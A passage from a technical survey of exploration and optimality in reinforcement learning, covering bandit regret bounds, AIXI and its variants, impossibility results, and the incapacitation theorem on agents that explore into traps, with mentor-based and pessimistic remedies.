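A still lighter tail requires giving up uniform goodness. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) proves that a uniformly good policy cannot have an exponentially falling tail. An agent that adapts its exploration to each bandit stops testing an arm once it looks clearly worse, so an unlucky start can make it stop testing the best arm. The paper also constructs a policy with an exponentially falling tail whose expected regret has the best possible worst-case order, $\sqrt{T}$. *Regret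 Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) derives the full trade-off between expected regret and the tail, and shows that an agent can achieve a lighter tail if it knows in advance how many steps it will run.

### Bounds that hold at finite times

The Lai–Robbins term can exceed the largest regret possible at a given time. For success rates of 0.501 and 0.5, the term is 6,900 at a million steps, although an agent that always pulled the worse lever would have a regret of only 1,000. Garivier and colleagues give an example with six levers whose success rates range from 0.5% to 5%. The term is then about $16\ln T$, or 112 after 1,000 steps, while an agent that chooses levers at random has a regret of only 27. In their simulations, the regret of posterior sampling can stay below the asymptotic bound at any horizon one could realistically observe.

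They therefore prove lower bounds for short runs. Their weakest assumption is that the agent pulls the best of $K$ arms at least as often as random choice would. The agent then pulls every suboptimal arm $a$ at least $T/(2K)$ times in expectation, if $T \le 1/(8\mathcal{K}_a)$. With two arms whose success rates are 0.501 and 0.5, this phase lasts 62,500 steps, and the agent pulls the worse arm in at least a quarter of them on average. Regret therefore grows roughly linearly at first and becomes logarithmic only after the agent has enough data to identify the best arm. With many arms or small gaps, an application may never reach this stage. For long runs, they find that the correction to $\ln T$ is negative and of order $\ln\ln T$, so the leading term alone overstates the unavoidable regret.

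An evaluator can also use a worst-case bound, which doesn't require knowing the gaps. For every agent and every $T \ge K$, there is a bandit with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1 in which expected regret is at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$. With two arms and a million steps, the bound is about 71. The hard bandit depends on $T$, and its gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$. The bound is therefore compatible with logarithmic regret in each fixed bandit. An agent that does well by this standard may do poorly by the one based on gaps. For example, Lattimore and Szepesvári note that MOSS attains the best worst-case order but can incur far more regret than necessary in particular bandits.

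## Checking whether the criterion can be met in general environments

The guarantees so far cover bandits, linear systems and Markov decision processes, mostly under conditions that let the agent recover from its mistakes. But many tasks have no recurring states, and some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of a chatbot, which cannot learn by visiting each state many times because the person it talks to never returns to the same state. Theorists of general agents therefore let every observation and reward depend on the entire history, and allow actions to have permanent effects. In classes of environments this large, they first have to check whether any agent can meet the criterion.

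### AIXI

AIXI extends Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts. Its hypotheses are all computable environments, with Solomonoff's prior weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$. After a history $h$, Bayes' rule gives posterior weights $w_\nu(h)$. The value of a policy in the mixture $\xi$ is the weighted average of its values in all these environments:

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu(h)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h).$$

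AIXI follows the policy that maximizes this value. To find its next action, it would have to average over everything it might observe next, choose the best response to each observation, and repeat this for every later step that matters. It has no separate rule for exploration, because the mixture value already includes the benefit of an informative action to later choices.

The mixture argument guarantees that AIXI's predictions become correct for the actions it takes, but not that those actions are the best ones.

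### Heaven and hell

Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* notes that some classes of environments have no self-optimizing policy. His heaven-and-hell example uses only two environments. In the first, going left at step 1 leads to heaven, where every reward is 1, and going right leads to hell, where every reward is 0. In the second, the directions are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected average reward of $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second, while the optimum is 1 in both. It falls short by at least 1/2 in one of them. No learning method can help, because the agent makes the only decision that affects its rewards before it has any data.

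This rules out self-optimization in any class that contains both environments, if we average the reward from step 1. Criteria that compare values only from the current history do not take this first choice into account.

### If any policy can do it, the Bayesian agent can

In 2002, Hutter proved that the Bayesian agent is self-optimizing for a class whenever any policy is. Let $\pi^\xi$ be the policy that maximizes the mixture value, $\tilde\pi$ any other policy, and $\mu$ the true environment. Then

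$$w_\mu\big(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^\xi}_\mu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi^\xi}_\nu\big) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\big(V^*_\nu - V^{\tilde\pi}_\nu\big).$$

The first inequality holds because no gap to the optimum is negative, and the second because $\pi^\xi$ has the highest weighted average value. If the gaps of $\tilde\pi$ tend to zero in every environment, the sum on the right does too, and so does the Bayesian agent's gap in the true environment. This convergence can be slow when $w_\mu$ is small. If the true environment has weight $1/1024$, a gap of 0.001 for $\tilde\pi$ gives the Bayesian agent a bound of 1.02, which is useless because values lie between 0 and 1. For a bound of 1%, the gap of $\tilde\pi$ must be about 0.00001.

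For average reward, the theorem compares a different Bayesian agent for each lifetime $m$. The discounted version follows a single agent through time and uses posterior weights. Hutter uses a martingale argument to show that the posterior weight of the true environment almost surely stays above some positive number.

The theorem applies to ergodic Markov decision processes, in which at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. Hutter's policy for a lifetime of $m$ steps acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps and then follows the policy that is best according to its estimates. The random phase takes up a fraction $m^{-1/3}$ of the lifetime, and the estimation error is also of order $m^{-1/3}$. With a million steps, the random phase lasts 10,000 steps, and the random phase and the estimation error each cause a loss of about 1%, up to constants.

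With discounting, the agent must become increasingly farsighted, so Hutter requires $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k$ to tend to 1. This holds for $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$ but not for geometric discounting. The condition is needed because self-optimization must hold after any history, including one in which an earlier policy explored badly. An agent with a growing horizon can ignore that history and explore again while losing only a negligible share of the value. With a fixed horizon, exploring again loses a fixed share. This is why the theorem does not contradict the bandit with one known arm, where the optimal Bayesian agent discounts geometrically and may abandon the better arm. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues concede in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* that there may be no widely recognized class with self-optimizing policies under geometric discounting.

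Hutter also proves that the Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal in every class of environments. It maximizes a weighted average of value across the class, and a policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in one would have a higher average. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the property does not distinguish between agents in that class.

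### Strong and weak optimality

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than self-optimization from every history, because it applies only to the histories that the agent produces. In every environment $\mu$ of the class, strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap $V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ to tend to zero on these histories, while weak asymptotic optimality requires only that its running average tend to zero.

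Whether such a policy exists depends on the effective horizon $H_t(p)$, the smallest $h$ for which the steps from $t$ to $t+h$ carry more than a fraction $p$ of the remaining discount weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, half of the weight is always on the next 69 steps, but with $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$ it is on about the next $t$ steps, so an agent at step one million has to plan about a million steps ahead.

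### Up or down

Lattimore and Hutter prove three negative results for the class of all deterministic computable environments. The first is that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the discount is computable. They define a policy as a deterministic function of the history.

The proof uses two actions, up and down. A block consists of the steps from $t$ to $t + H_t(1/4)$, which is 29 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

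1. In environment $\mu$, up always pays 1/2 and down always pays 0. The optimal value is 1/2 at every step.
2. Suppose $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal. If it plays down throughout a block that starts at $t$, it earns nothing on more than a quarter of the remaining weight, so its value at $t$ is below $\frac12\cdot\frac34 = \frac38$. The gap to the optimum is then more than 1/8. Since the gap tends to zero, this can happen only finitely often, so there is a time $T$ after which $\pi$ never begins a whole block of downs.
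3. Now consider an environment $\nu$ that is identical to $\mu$ before $T$. From $T$ on, up still pays 1/2, and down still pays 0 until the agent has played down throughout a block that started at $T$ or later. From the last step of that block onwards, down pays 1.
4. In $\mu$, $\pi$ never completes such a block. It receives the same rewards in $\nu$, so it makes the same choices and never completes one there either. Its value in $\nu$ never exceeds 1/2.
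5. A policy that plays down at every step from any $t \ge T$ earns 0 on at most a quarter of the weight and 1 on the rest. Its value is at least 3/4, so the gap for $\pi$ is at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ on.
6. A program can compute $\nu$ from the number $T$ and the discount. So $\nu$ belongs to the class, and $\pi$ is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

The environment $\nu$ contains a lock that opens only after 29 down actions in a row. A deterministic agent has to stop testing for locks at some point, and the environment may gain one after that.

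The second result is that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal, whatever the discount. If a program computes $\pi$, an environment can run the same program and give a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the output. The policy $\pi$ then always receives 0 when it could have received 1. Cohen and colleagues say that a simple modification extends the result to randomized policies. For example, an environment can reward whichever of two actions the agent is less likely to take, which limits the agent to a reward of about 1/2 per step. Lattimore and Hutter note that such an environment is roughly as complex as the agent itself, and think that the world is generally not adversarial in this way. But they see a risk of an endless race in complexity if the environment also contains learning agents.

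The third result is that with $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, computable or not, because exploring far enough ahead always takes a fixed fraction of the agent's lifetime. The proof is similar, but down now gives a reward of 1/4 before the lock opens, and opening the lock requires playing down from some step $t$ to step $2t$. If an agent did this infinitely often in an environment without a lock, its value would be at least 1/16 below optimal during the first half of each such period. Those steps make up a quarter of all steps up to $2t$, so the average gap would repeatedly return to at least 1/64. If the agent eventually stops doing this, it misses a lock that would have raised its value from at most 1/2 to at least 5/8.

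### A weakly optimal agent

With geometric discounting, the horizon is fixed and exploration can become a negligible share of all steps. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly asymptotically optimal agent for this case. It lists all deterministic computable environments and normally acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it also begins a burst of about $\ln t$ random actions.

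The agent permanently discards an environment once the data contradict it, and it never discards the true one, so it eventually settles on some environment $\nu$. Acting optimally for $\nu$ then leaves no gap on average. If it left one, infinitely many bursts would begin when the gap is large, and in each burst the agent would have a fixed positive chance of choosing exactly the actions that are optimal for the true environment over the effective horizon. It would eventually choose them, and the result would contradict $\nu$, which the agent never discards. The bursts themselves add little to the average gap, because they take up at most about $(\ln T)^2/2$ of the first $T$ steps in expectation, or 95 steps in the first million.

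Lattimore and Hutter give no convergence rate, and the lock shows how slow the agent can be. A run of 29 downs takes about a billion random actions on average, and the agent needs around $10^{20{,}000}$ steps to make that many.

They expect the result to extend to horizons that grow no faster than $\ln t$, and the impossibility result to extend to horizons that grow in proportion to $t$.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

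Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. In 2010, Laurent Orseau proved that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key step in his proof is showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

For example, suppose that a Bayesian agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ considers the environment $\mu$, which has no lock, and environments $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$, where $\nu_T$ has a lock that works from step $T$ on. A test of 29 downs lowers the agent's value by 0.13 if there is no lock and raises it by at most 0.25 if there is one. The agent therefore starts a test only while it assigns the remaining locks a total probability of at least about one third.

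In $\mu$, every test fails. A failed test that began at step $s$ rules out every lock that worked by then and leaves only those with $T > s$. Since the weights sum to 1, the total weight of the remaining locks tends to zero as $s$ grows, and after finitely many tests it is too small to justify another test. But if the true environment is $\nu_T$, with $T$ later than the end of the last test, the agent sees the same rewards as in $\mu$. It therefore never opens the lock, and its value is at least 1/4 too low at every step from $T$ on.

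As in the bandit, stopping is the best choice when averaged over the agent's prior. But weak optimality requires good performance in every environment of the class, including those the prior gives very little weight. Lattimore and Hutter believe AIXI would become weakly optimal if it also explored in bursts.

### BayesExp and Thompson sampling

Lattimore and Hutter's BayesExp (2014) combines AIXI with a knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions for the information they provide. It normally acts like AIXI, but when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it explores for a full effective horizon. The threshold falls over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal.

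The version of Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues studied in 2016 draws an environment and acts as if it were the true one for a whole effective horizon before drawing again. If it assigns a 1% probability to a lock working, it tests that lock in one of every hundred draws on average. AIXI would never start the test, because the probability is below one third.

Catt and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as asymptotically optimal in expectation, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the optimal value tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal, which is a different condition, and add that it is not strongly optimal. Each draw commits the agent for a whole horizon, so an unlucky draw lowers its value considerably, however rare such draws become. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* also bounds the agent's regret, which is the reward it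 loses while learning. Regret grows more slowly than time if the environment always lets the agent recover from its mistakes, which heaven and hell do not.

### How randomness makes strong optimality possible

The "up or down" proof depends on the policy being deterministic. A deterministic policy either plays a whole block of downs infinitely often, and its value drops each time, or eventually stops playing such blocks. A randomized agent can let the probability of such a test tend to zero and still carry out infinitely many tests. Its value is an average over its future random choices, so a very unlikely test barely changes it.

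For example, suppose an agent plays down with probability $t^{-1/29}$ at each step $t$, independently, and up otherwise. This probability tends to zero, and so does the agent's gap in the environment without a lock. The probability of 29 downs in a row is about $1/t$. The sum of these probabilities over separate blocks of 29 steps diverges, so with probability 1 the agent plays infinitely many blocks of all downs and opens any lock that needs 29 downs. However, the probability of playing down is still 62% at step one million and doesn't fall to 10% until step $10^{29}$.

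The agent must make a new random choice at every step. If it committed to 29 downs in advance, its value would drop whenever it did so, and strong optimality would fail.

### The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Cohen and colleagues' Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, applies this idea to all computable environments, including random ones. It normally acts like AIXI, but it may also follow an expedition, a plan for the next $m$ steps that maximizes the expected information gain. The information gain is the relative entropy of the agent's posterior after the expedition with respect to its posterior before it. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length $m$, including those that it could have begun up to $m-1$ steps earlier. It takes the action that a given expedition prescribes with probability

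$$\rho = \min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta \cdot \text{expected information gain}\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a constant. The first term ensures that the probabilities of all expeditions never add up to more than 1.

If Inq gives a lock a probability of 1%, a complete test has an expected information gain of 0.056 nats. With $\eta = 1$, the first term is smaller, so Inq takes the next action of the 29-step expedition with probability $1/25{,}230$. To complete the test, it has to keep choosing exploration at successive steps.

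The proof that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal has four steps:

1. Inq's prior has finite entropy, so the total amount of information it can expect to gain is finite. To ensure this, Cohen and colleagues use weights that fall slightly faster than $2^{-K(\nu)}$.
2. If expeditions of some length stayed informative, Inq would keep completing them with a probability that does not vanish, and it would gain an infinite amount of information. The probability of exploring therefore tends to zero.
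3. Since even the most informative expedition of each length eventually teaches Inq almost nothing, its predictions become correct for every course of action over any fixed number of steps, including actions it rarely takes.
4. If the horizon is bounded, a fixed number of steps carries nearly all of the value. The policy that is best according to Inq's predictions is then nearly optimal, and Inq almost always follows it.

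A horizon is bounded if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a fixed number of steps that, counted from any time, contains all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight. Geometric discounting satisfies this. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

The proof also bounds how long Inq explores, but only loosely. The expected sum of $\rho^{m+1}$ over all time is at most $m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)/w_\mu$, where $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is the entropy of the prior. With 1,024 equally likely environments and $\eta = 1$, Inq gives one-step expeditions a probability of at least 0.1 on at most about 710,000 steps in expectation. For ten-step expeditions with a probability of at least 0.0005, the bound is about $10^{41}$ steps.

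Cohen and colleagues compared an approximate version of Inq with BayesExp and Thompson sampling in square grid worlds. One cell contained a dispenser that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 when the agent entered the cell. They averaged results over 50 simulations with $\gamma = 0.99$, and each agent planned six steps ahead. On a 10 × 10 grid, all three agents performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again performed similarly and did better than Thompson sampling.

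Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the planning limit. When Thompson sampling drew an environment with a dispenser more than six steps away, it could not plan a route and moved at random, while the other two agents always had a reason to visit new cells. The experiment suggests that seeking information is practical when the class is small. It doesn't test strong optimality, because six steps carry only 6% of the discount weight at $\gamma = 0.99$ and, as Cohen and colleagues note, good exploration in a grid world just means visiting new cells.

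### Self-AIXI and AIQI

AIXI has to search through all its possible futures. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces this search with learning. Besides the mixture over environments, the agent has a mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions from its past ones. It estimates the value of each available action assuming it will then act as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

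Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference in mixture value between Self-AIXI and AIXI tends to zero under two assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. The second is that its expected gap to AIXI after the worst possible action is at most $c$ times its expected gap after its own action, for some $c < 1/\gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this means the gap after the worst action can be at most about 1% larger. They conjecture that this second assumption usually holds. Even if it does, the theorem only shows that Self-AIXI becomes as good as AIXI, which may itself have stopped exploring. They also prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing under a further assumption, but have not found an interesting class that satisfies it.

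In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) regard the assumptions behind Self-AIXI's convergence as unjustified. They remove the assumption about the worst action by letting the agent choose a random action with a small fixed probability. With this change, Self-AIXI's gap to the optimum eventually stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ that depends on that probability.

Kim and Lee also introduce AIQI, which uses Bayesian prediction to forecast the discounted reward that will follow each action, given its own future behaviour. It does this without modelling the environment, then takes the action with the highest forecast, or a random action with probability $\tau$. Kim and Lee prove that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically $\varepsilon$-optimal, so its gap almost surely ends up at or below $\varepsilon$. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon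 = 0.1$, their theorem requires AIQI to forecast rewards over 917 steps, to distinguish at least 10,000 levels of total reward, and to use a $\tau$ of at most 1/10,000. With these settings, AIQI needs about $10^{125}$ steps to open a lock that takes 29 downs, unless its forecasts already account for the possibility of a lock.

The theorem assumes a grain of truth, which here means that AIQI's hypotheses about future rewards include the correct one. This assumption is circular because the rewards depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee resolve the circularity with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves query it. The oracle answers at random when no fixed answer would be consistent.

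AIQI is generally not self-optimizing. If it learns from data that another policy produced, it forecasts that policy's rewards, so the action that looks best may not be the one an optimal plan would start with.

### What a computer can run

No computer can run AIXI or Inq with the class of all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that AIXI isn't even limit computable, so no program can keep revising its answer until it settles on AIXI's action. But programs can approximate AIXI in this way to within any $\varepsilon$ of its optimal value, and a limit-computable agent can also be weakly asymptotically optimal. Neither result gives a usable agent, because nobody can tell when the program has made its last revision.

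Hutter constructed AIXItl, a computable variant of AIXI that he calls "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent limited to computing time $t$ and program length $l$. Its computing time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$, which is about $10^{30}$ times $t$ for programs of 100 bits. Because AIXItl is computable, it cannot be weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

Agents that meet the criterion are easier to compute for smaller classes of environments. Inq is computable for a finite class of computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter's agent is computable given a source of random bits if a program can list all the environments in its class. A program can list, for example, all finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

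The table lists the main results, with geometric discounting standing for all bounded horizons.

| Class | Discounting | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven and hell | none (average reward) | self-optimizing | impossible |
| Countably many ergodic Markov decision processes | none, or growing horizon with $\gamma_{k+1}/\gamma_k \to 1$ | self-optimizing | the Bayesian agent |
| Deterministic computable | any computable discount | strong | impossible for deterministic policies |
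| Deterministic computable | any | weak | impossible for computable policies |
| Deterministic computable | $1/(k(k+1))$ | weak | impossible for deterministic policies |
| Deterministic computable | geometric | weak | agent with random bursts |
| All computable | geometric | weak | AIXI fails, BayesExp succeeds |
| All computable | geometric | gap tends to zero in mean | Thompson sampling |
| All computable | geometric | strong | Inq |
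| Any class for which the grain of truth holds | geometric | strong, up to $\varepsilon$ | AIQI |

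## What an agent that meets the criterion may still do badly

With geometric discounting, Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. It may still do permanent damage while exploring, or take longer than anyone can wait to find the right action. A Bayesian agent that explores less avoids some of the damage, but its behaviour may depend on its prior forever.

### A button nobody has pressed

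Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step until it presses a button, which it may do at any time. In environment A, the button leads to hell (reward 0 forever), and in environment B it leads to heaven (reward 1 forever). The agent cannot tell A from B until it presses the button.

In B, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press the button with probability 1. Otherwise, in some runs its value would settle at 1/2 while the optimal value is 1. In A, the agent sees the same rewards until it presses, so it makes the same choices and presses there too. After that it receives no reward whatever it does, so every action is optimal and the agent also meets the criterion in A.

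A Bayesian agent that maximizes expected reward presses only if it gives B a probability above 1/2. If its prior gives B 1%, it never presses, so it survives in A but fails the criterion in B.

### The incapacitation theorem

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually causes every conceivable event, unless the event becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either ends up destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, which they call incapacitation.

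An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring, and there are a fixed computable plan, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that following the plan for $k$ steps from any of these situations causes the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", which means that the agent's value never approaches 1 in the true environment. The proof resembles the one about locks in the previous section, with heaven behind the lock.

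1. Pick any plan of $m$ steps and any recognizable situation that recurs for ever. Suppose that the agent completes the plan from this situation only $n$ times.
2. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves like the true one until the agent has completed the plan $n+1$ times, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. A program can compute $\nu$, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too.
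3. The agent never completes the plan again, so $\nu$ and the true environment look the same to it. Whenever it is one step away from completing the plan, the optimal value in $\nu$ is 1, while its own value stays below 1 because of No Heaven. If this happens infinitely often, the gap does not tend to zero, which is a contradiction.
4. It does happen infinitely often. With a one-step plan, the agent is one step away every time the situation recurs. With a longer plan, the same argument applied to the first $m-1$ steps shows that the agent completes those infinitely often.
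5. The agent therefore tries every plan infinitely often, including the one that destroys it. It survives $n$ separate attempts with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero.

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the probability of survival is below 1% after 459 attempts.

For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that take up a positive share of all steps. An agent that reaches a cliff edge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can step back every time without harming its average.

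As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump to find out whether it could fly.

### How much depends on the conditions

No Heaven is a mild condition. It allows the maximal reward infinitely often, as long as the value stays away from 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a single zero every 100 steps keeps the value at or below 0.994. If the designers decided to give an agent maximal rewards forever, an agent that recognized this could stop exploring, but that would amount to freezing its policy. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even when the condition fails.

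The theorem applies to agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer who knows that the button is deadly can remove B from the agent's class of environments, and the agent then has no reason to press it. But to protect the agent fully, she would need to know about every danger it might meet, including those she has never thought of.

The word "incapacitated" may also suggest more than the theorem proves. Suppose the danger fades, so that the $n$-th attempt destroys the agent with probability $1/(n+1)^2$. The agent then survives infinitely many attempts with probability 1/2. The probability of destruction per attempt eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, so destruction counts as inaccessible, even though the agent has lost no ability and only its surroundings have become safer. The paper concedes that an event can become inaccessible for "esoteric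 reasons". It also notes that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that could no longer do so would have lost much of its ordinary capacity.

The theorem doesn't bound the time until destruction either. Suppose that at each step $t$ an agent has probability $1/t$ of trying a plan that carries a 1% risk of destroying it. In a million steps it makes about 14 attempts and has an 87% chance of surviving them. This is little comfort to anyone who relies on the optimality guarantee, because an agent that explores so rarely will also take very long to find anything good.

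### Regret and mistakes that can be undone

Regret does count the damage. In environment A, an agent that presses the button loses 1/2 at every later step.

As in the heaven-and-hell example, no agent can keep its regret small in both environments. Whatever the probability that the agent ever presses the button, its expected regret in one of them grows in the long run by at least 1/4 per step. Here the agent may wait as long as it likes before choosing, but waiting doesn't help, because it learns nothing about the button until it presses it.

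Theorists therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Roughly, an environment is recoverable if the difference in expected future value between an agent that has behaved perfectly for $t$ steps and one that has behaved arbitrarily badly tends to zero as $t$ grows. Under this assumption, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* connects asymptotic optimality with regret that grows more slowly than time.

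Suppose each mistake disables a robot for 100 steps. If it makes mistakes at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it loses about 2,000 of the first million steps, or 0.2%, and the share tends to zero. The environment is recoverable if the robot's effective horizon keeps growing, because each repair then takes up a shrinking part of that horizon. Now suppose repairing a mistake made at step $t$ takes another $t$ steps. The robot can still undo every mistake, but on the same schedule it is always under repair, and its regret grows at the maximal rate. With a fixed horizon, it would still be weakly asymptotically optimal, because the gap between its value and the optimal value is large only around its rare mistakes.

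An agent designed for environments where it can recover from any mistake has no reason to avoid traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* calls it well known that agents with low regret in ergodic Markov decision processes fall into traps in environments that have them. The paper compares this problem to that of parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings nearly recoverable, so that she may break an arm but not her neck, until she can judge which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

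### Mentors and pessimism

The same paper proposes an agent, Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the action it believes is best. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. As with Inq, the total information it can gain is finite, so the probability of deferring tends to zero. If its horizon is bounded, any shortfall in its value relative to the mentor's almost surely tends to zero.

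This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality. If the mentor never presses the button in environment B, Mentee may never press it either and receive 1/2 forever when it could have received 1.

Mentee is also only partly safe. Its exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it can still enter a trap when it follows the policy it estimates to be best. Its prior treats the mentor's policy and the environment as independent, so watching the mentor avoid the button does not raise the probability Mentee assigns to the button being harmful. Whether Mentee presses it depends on how much weight the prior gives to heaven. If Mentee ends up in hell, the guarantee still holds, because it compares Mentee with what the mentor could achieve from Mentee's current position.

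Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid, averaging over 20 simulations. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor moved at random but knew where the traps were and avoided them. Mentee did better than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than its mentor, deferring to it on about 7% of steps. The mentor's perfect knowledge made this an easy case, since a human mentor may not recognize every danger.

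Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning is stricter. According to *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. In a fully observable environment with finitely many states, its regret is finite if the mentor always has some chance of picking the best action.

In the button example, a mentor makes low regret possible. Suppose the mentor knows which environment it is in, never presses in A, and presses with a probability of 1% per step in B. An agent that lets the mentor act until it sees a press loses about 50 in B and nothing in A. The mentor provides the information that the agent could not safely collect itself. But in environments without recurring states, the agent can't wait to see what the mentor does in a given state, because it may never be in that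 state again.

A pessimistic agent can be cautious without a mentor. It considers every hypothesis it still finds plausible and picks the policy with the best worst case. If A and B are both plausible, pressing gives 0 in the worst case and not pressing gives 1/2, so the agent never presses, even if it thinks B has a probability of 60%. This keeps it safe in A, but in B it loses 1/2 at every step forever.

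The designer of a pessimistic agent has to decide which hypotheses count as plausible. If the agent ignores a hypothesis because its weight is too low, it may take an action that, under that hypothesis, leads to hell, a state of low reward it can't escape. If it takes every computable environment seriously, every action leads to hell under some hypothesis, and it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Cohen and Hutter have studied pessimistic agents for general environments. A related approach permits only actions after which the agent can probably return to its present state.

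### A prior that enforces any policy

The Bayesian agent survived environment A because its prior gave hell enough weight. Such a prior can also keep an agent from ever trying a harmless action. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any computable policy $\pi$ they choose, as long as its expected reward does not fall too close to zero.

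Let $\xi$ be AIXI's original mixture of all computable environments. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 for ever once the agent deviates. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows. While the agent follows $\pi$, both parts predict the same observations and rewards, so the posterior weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent deviates, its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, since $\nu$ contributes nothing. If it follows $\pi$, its expected value is the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$. AIXI therefore follows $\pi$ whenever that value exceeds $\varepsilon$.

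In the 0.6/0.5 bandit, if $\pi$ always pulls the right lever, which is the worse one, an agent with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is 99% sure that touching the left lever leads to hell. It expects at most 0.0099 from the left lever and about 0.5 from the right one, so it pulls the right lever forever. Its predictions about the right lever become correct, and it never observes anything that contradicts its belief about the left one. Similarly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI predict only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half right.

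Such a prior harms AIXI's predictions far less than its actions. The new prior gives every environment at least 1/200 of its original weight, so the bound on the total prediction error rises by only $\ln 200$, or 5.3 nats. But Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's behaviour can change completely and permanently.

They also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps and two actions. Each program begins with $m$ extra bits, and a 1 in position $t$ swaps the agent's two actions at step $t$. All combinations of swaps are equally likely, so every sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of rewards. All policies are then optimal for AIXI, so its behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. This prior is less robust than the dogmatic one because it stops working if the agent's lifetime increases.

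Hutter's computable variant AIXItl runs only programs that it can prove do not overstate their own value. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a reference machine for which Peano arithmetic, a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, cannot prove this of any program. AIXItl then has no programs to choose from, however much time it gets.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

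Pareto optimality doesn't depend on the prior, but every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction, starting from the assumption that another policy $\tilde\pi$ does at least as well as a given policy $\pi$ in every environment and better in one.

1. The two policies must differ somewhere, so there is a history $h$ that both could produce and after which they choose different actions.
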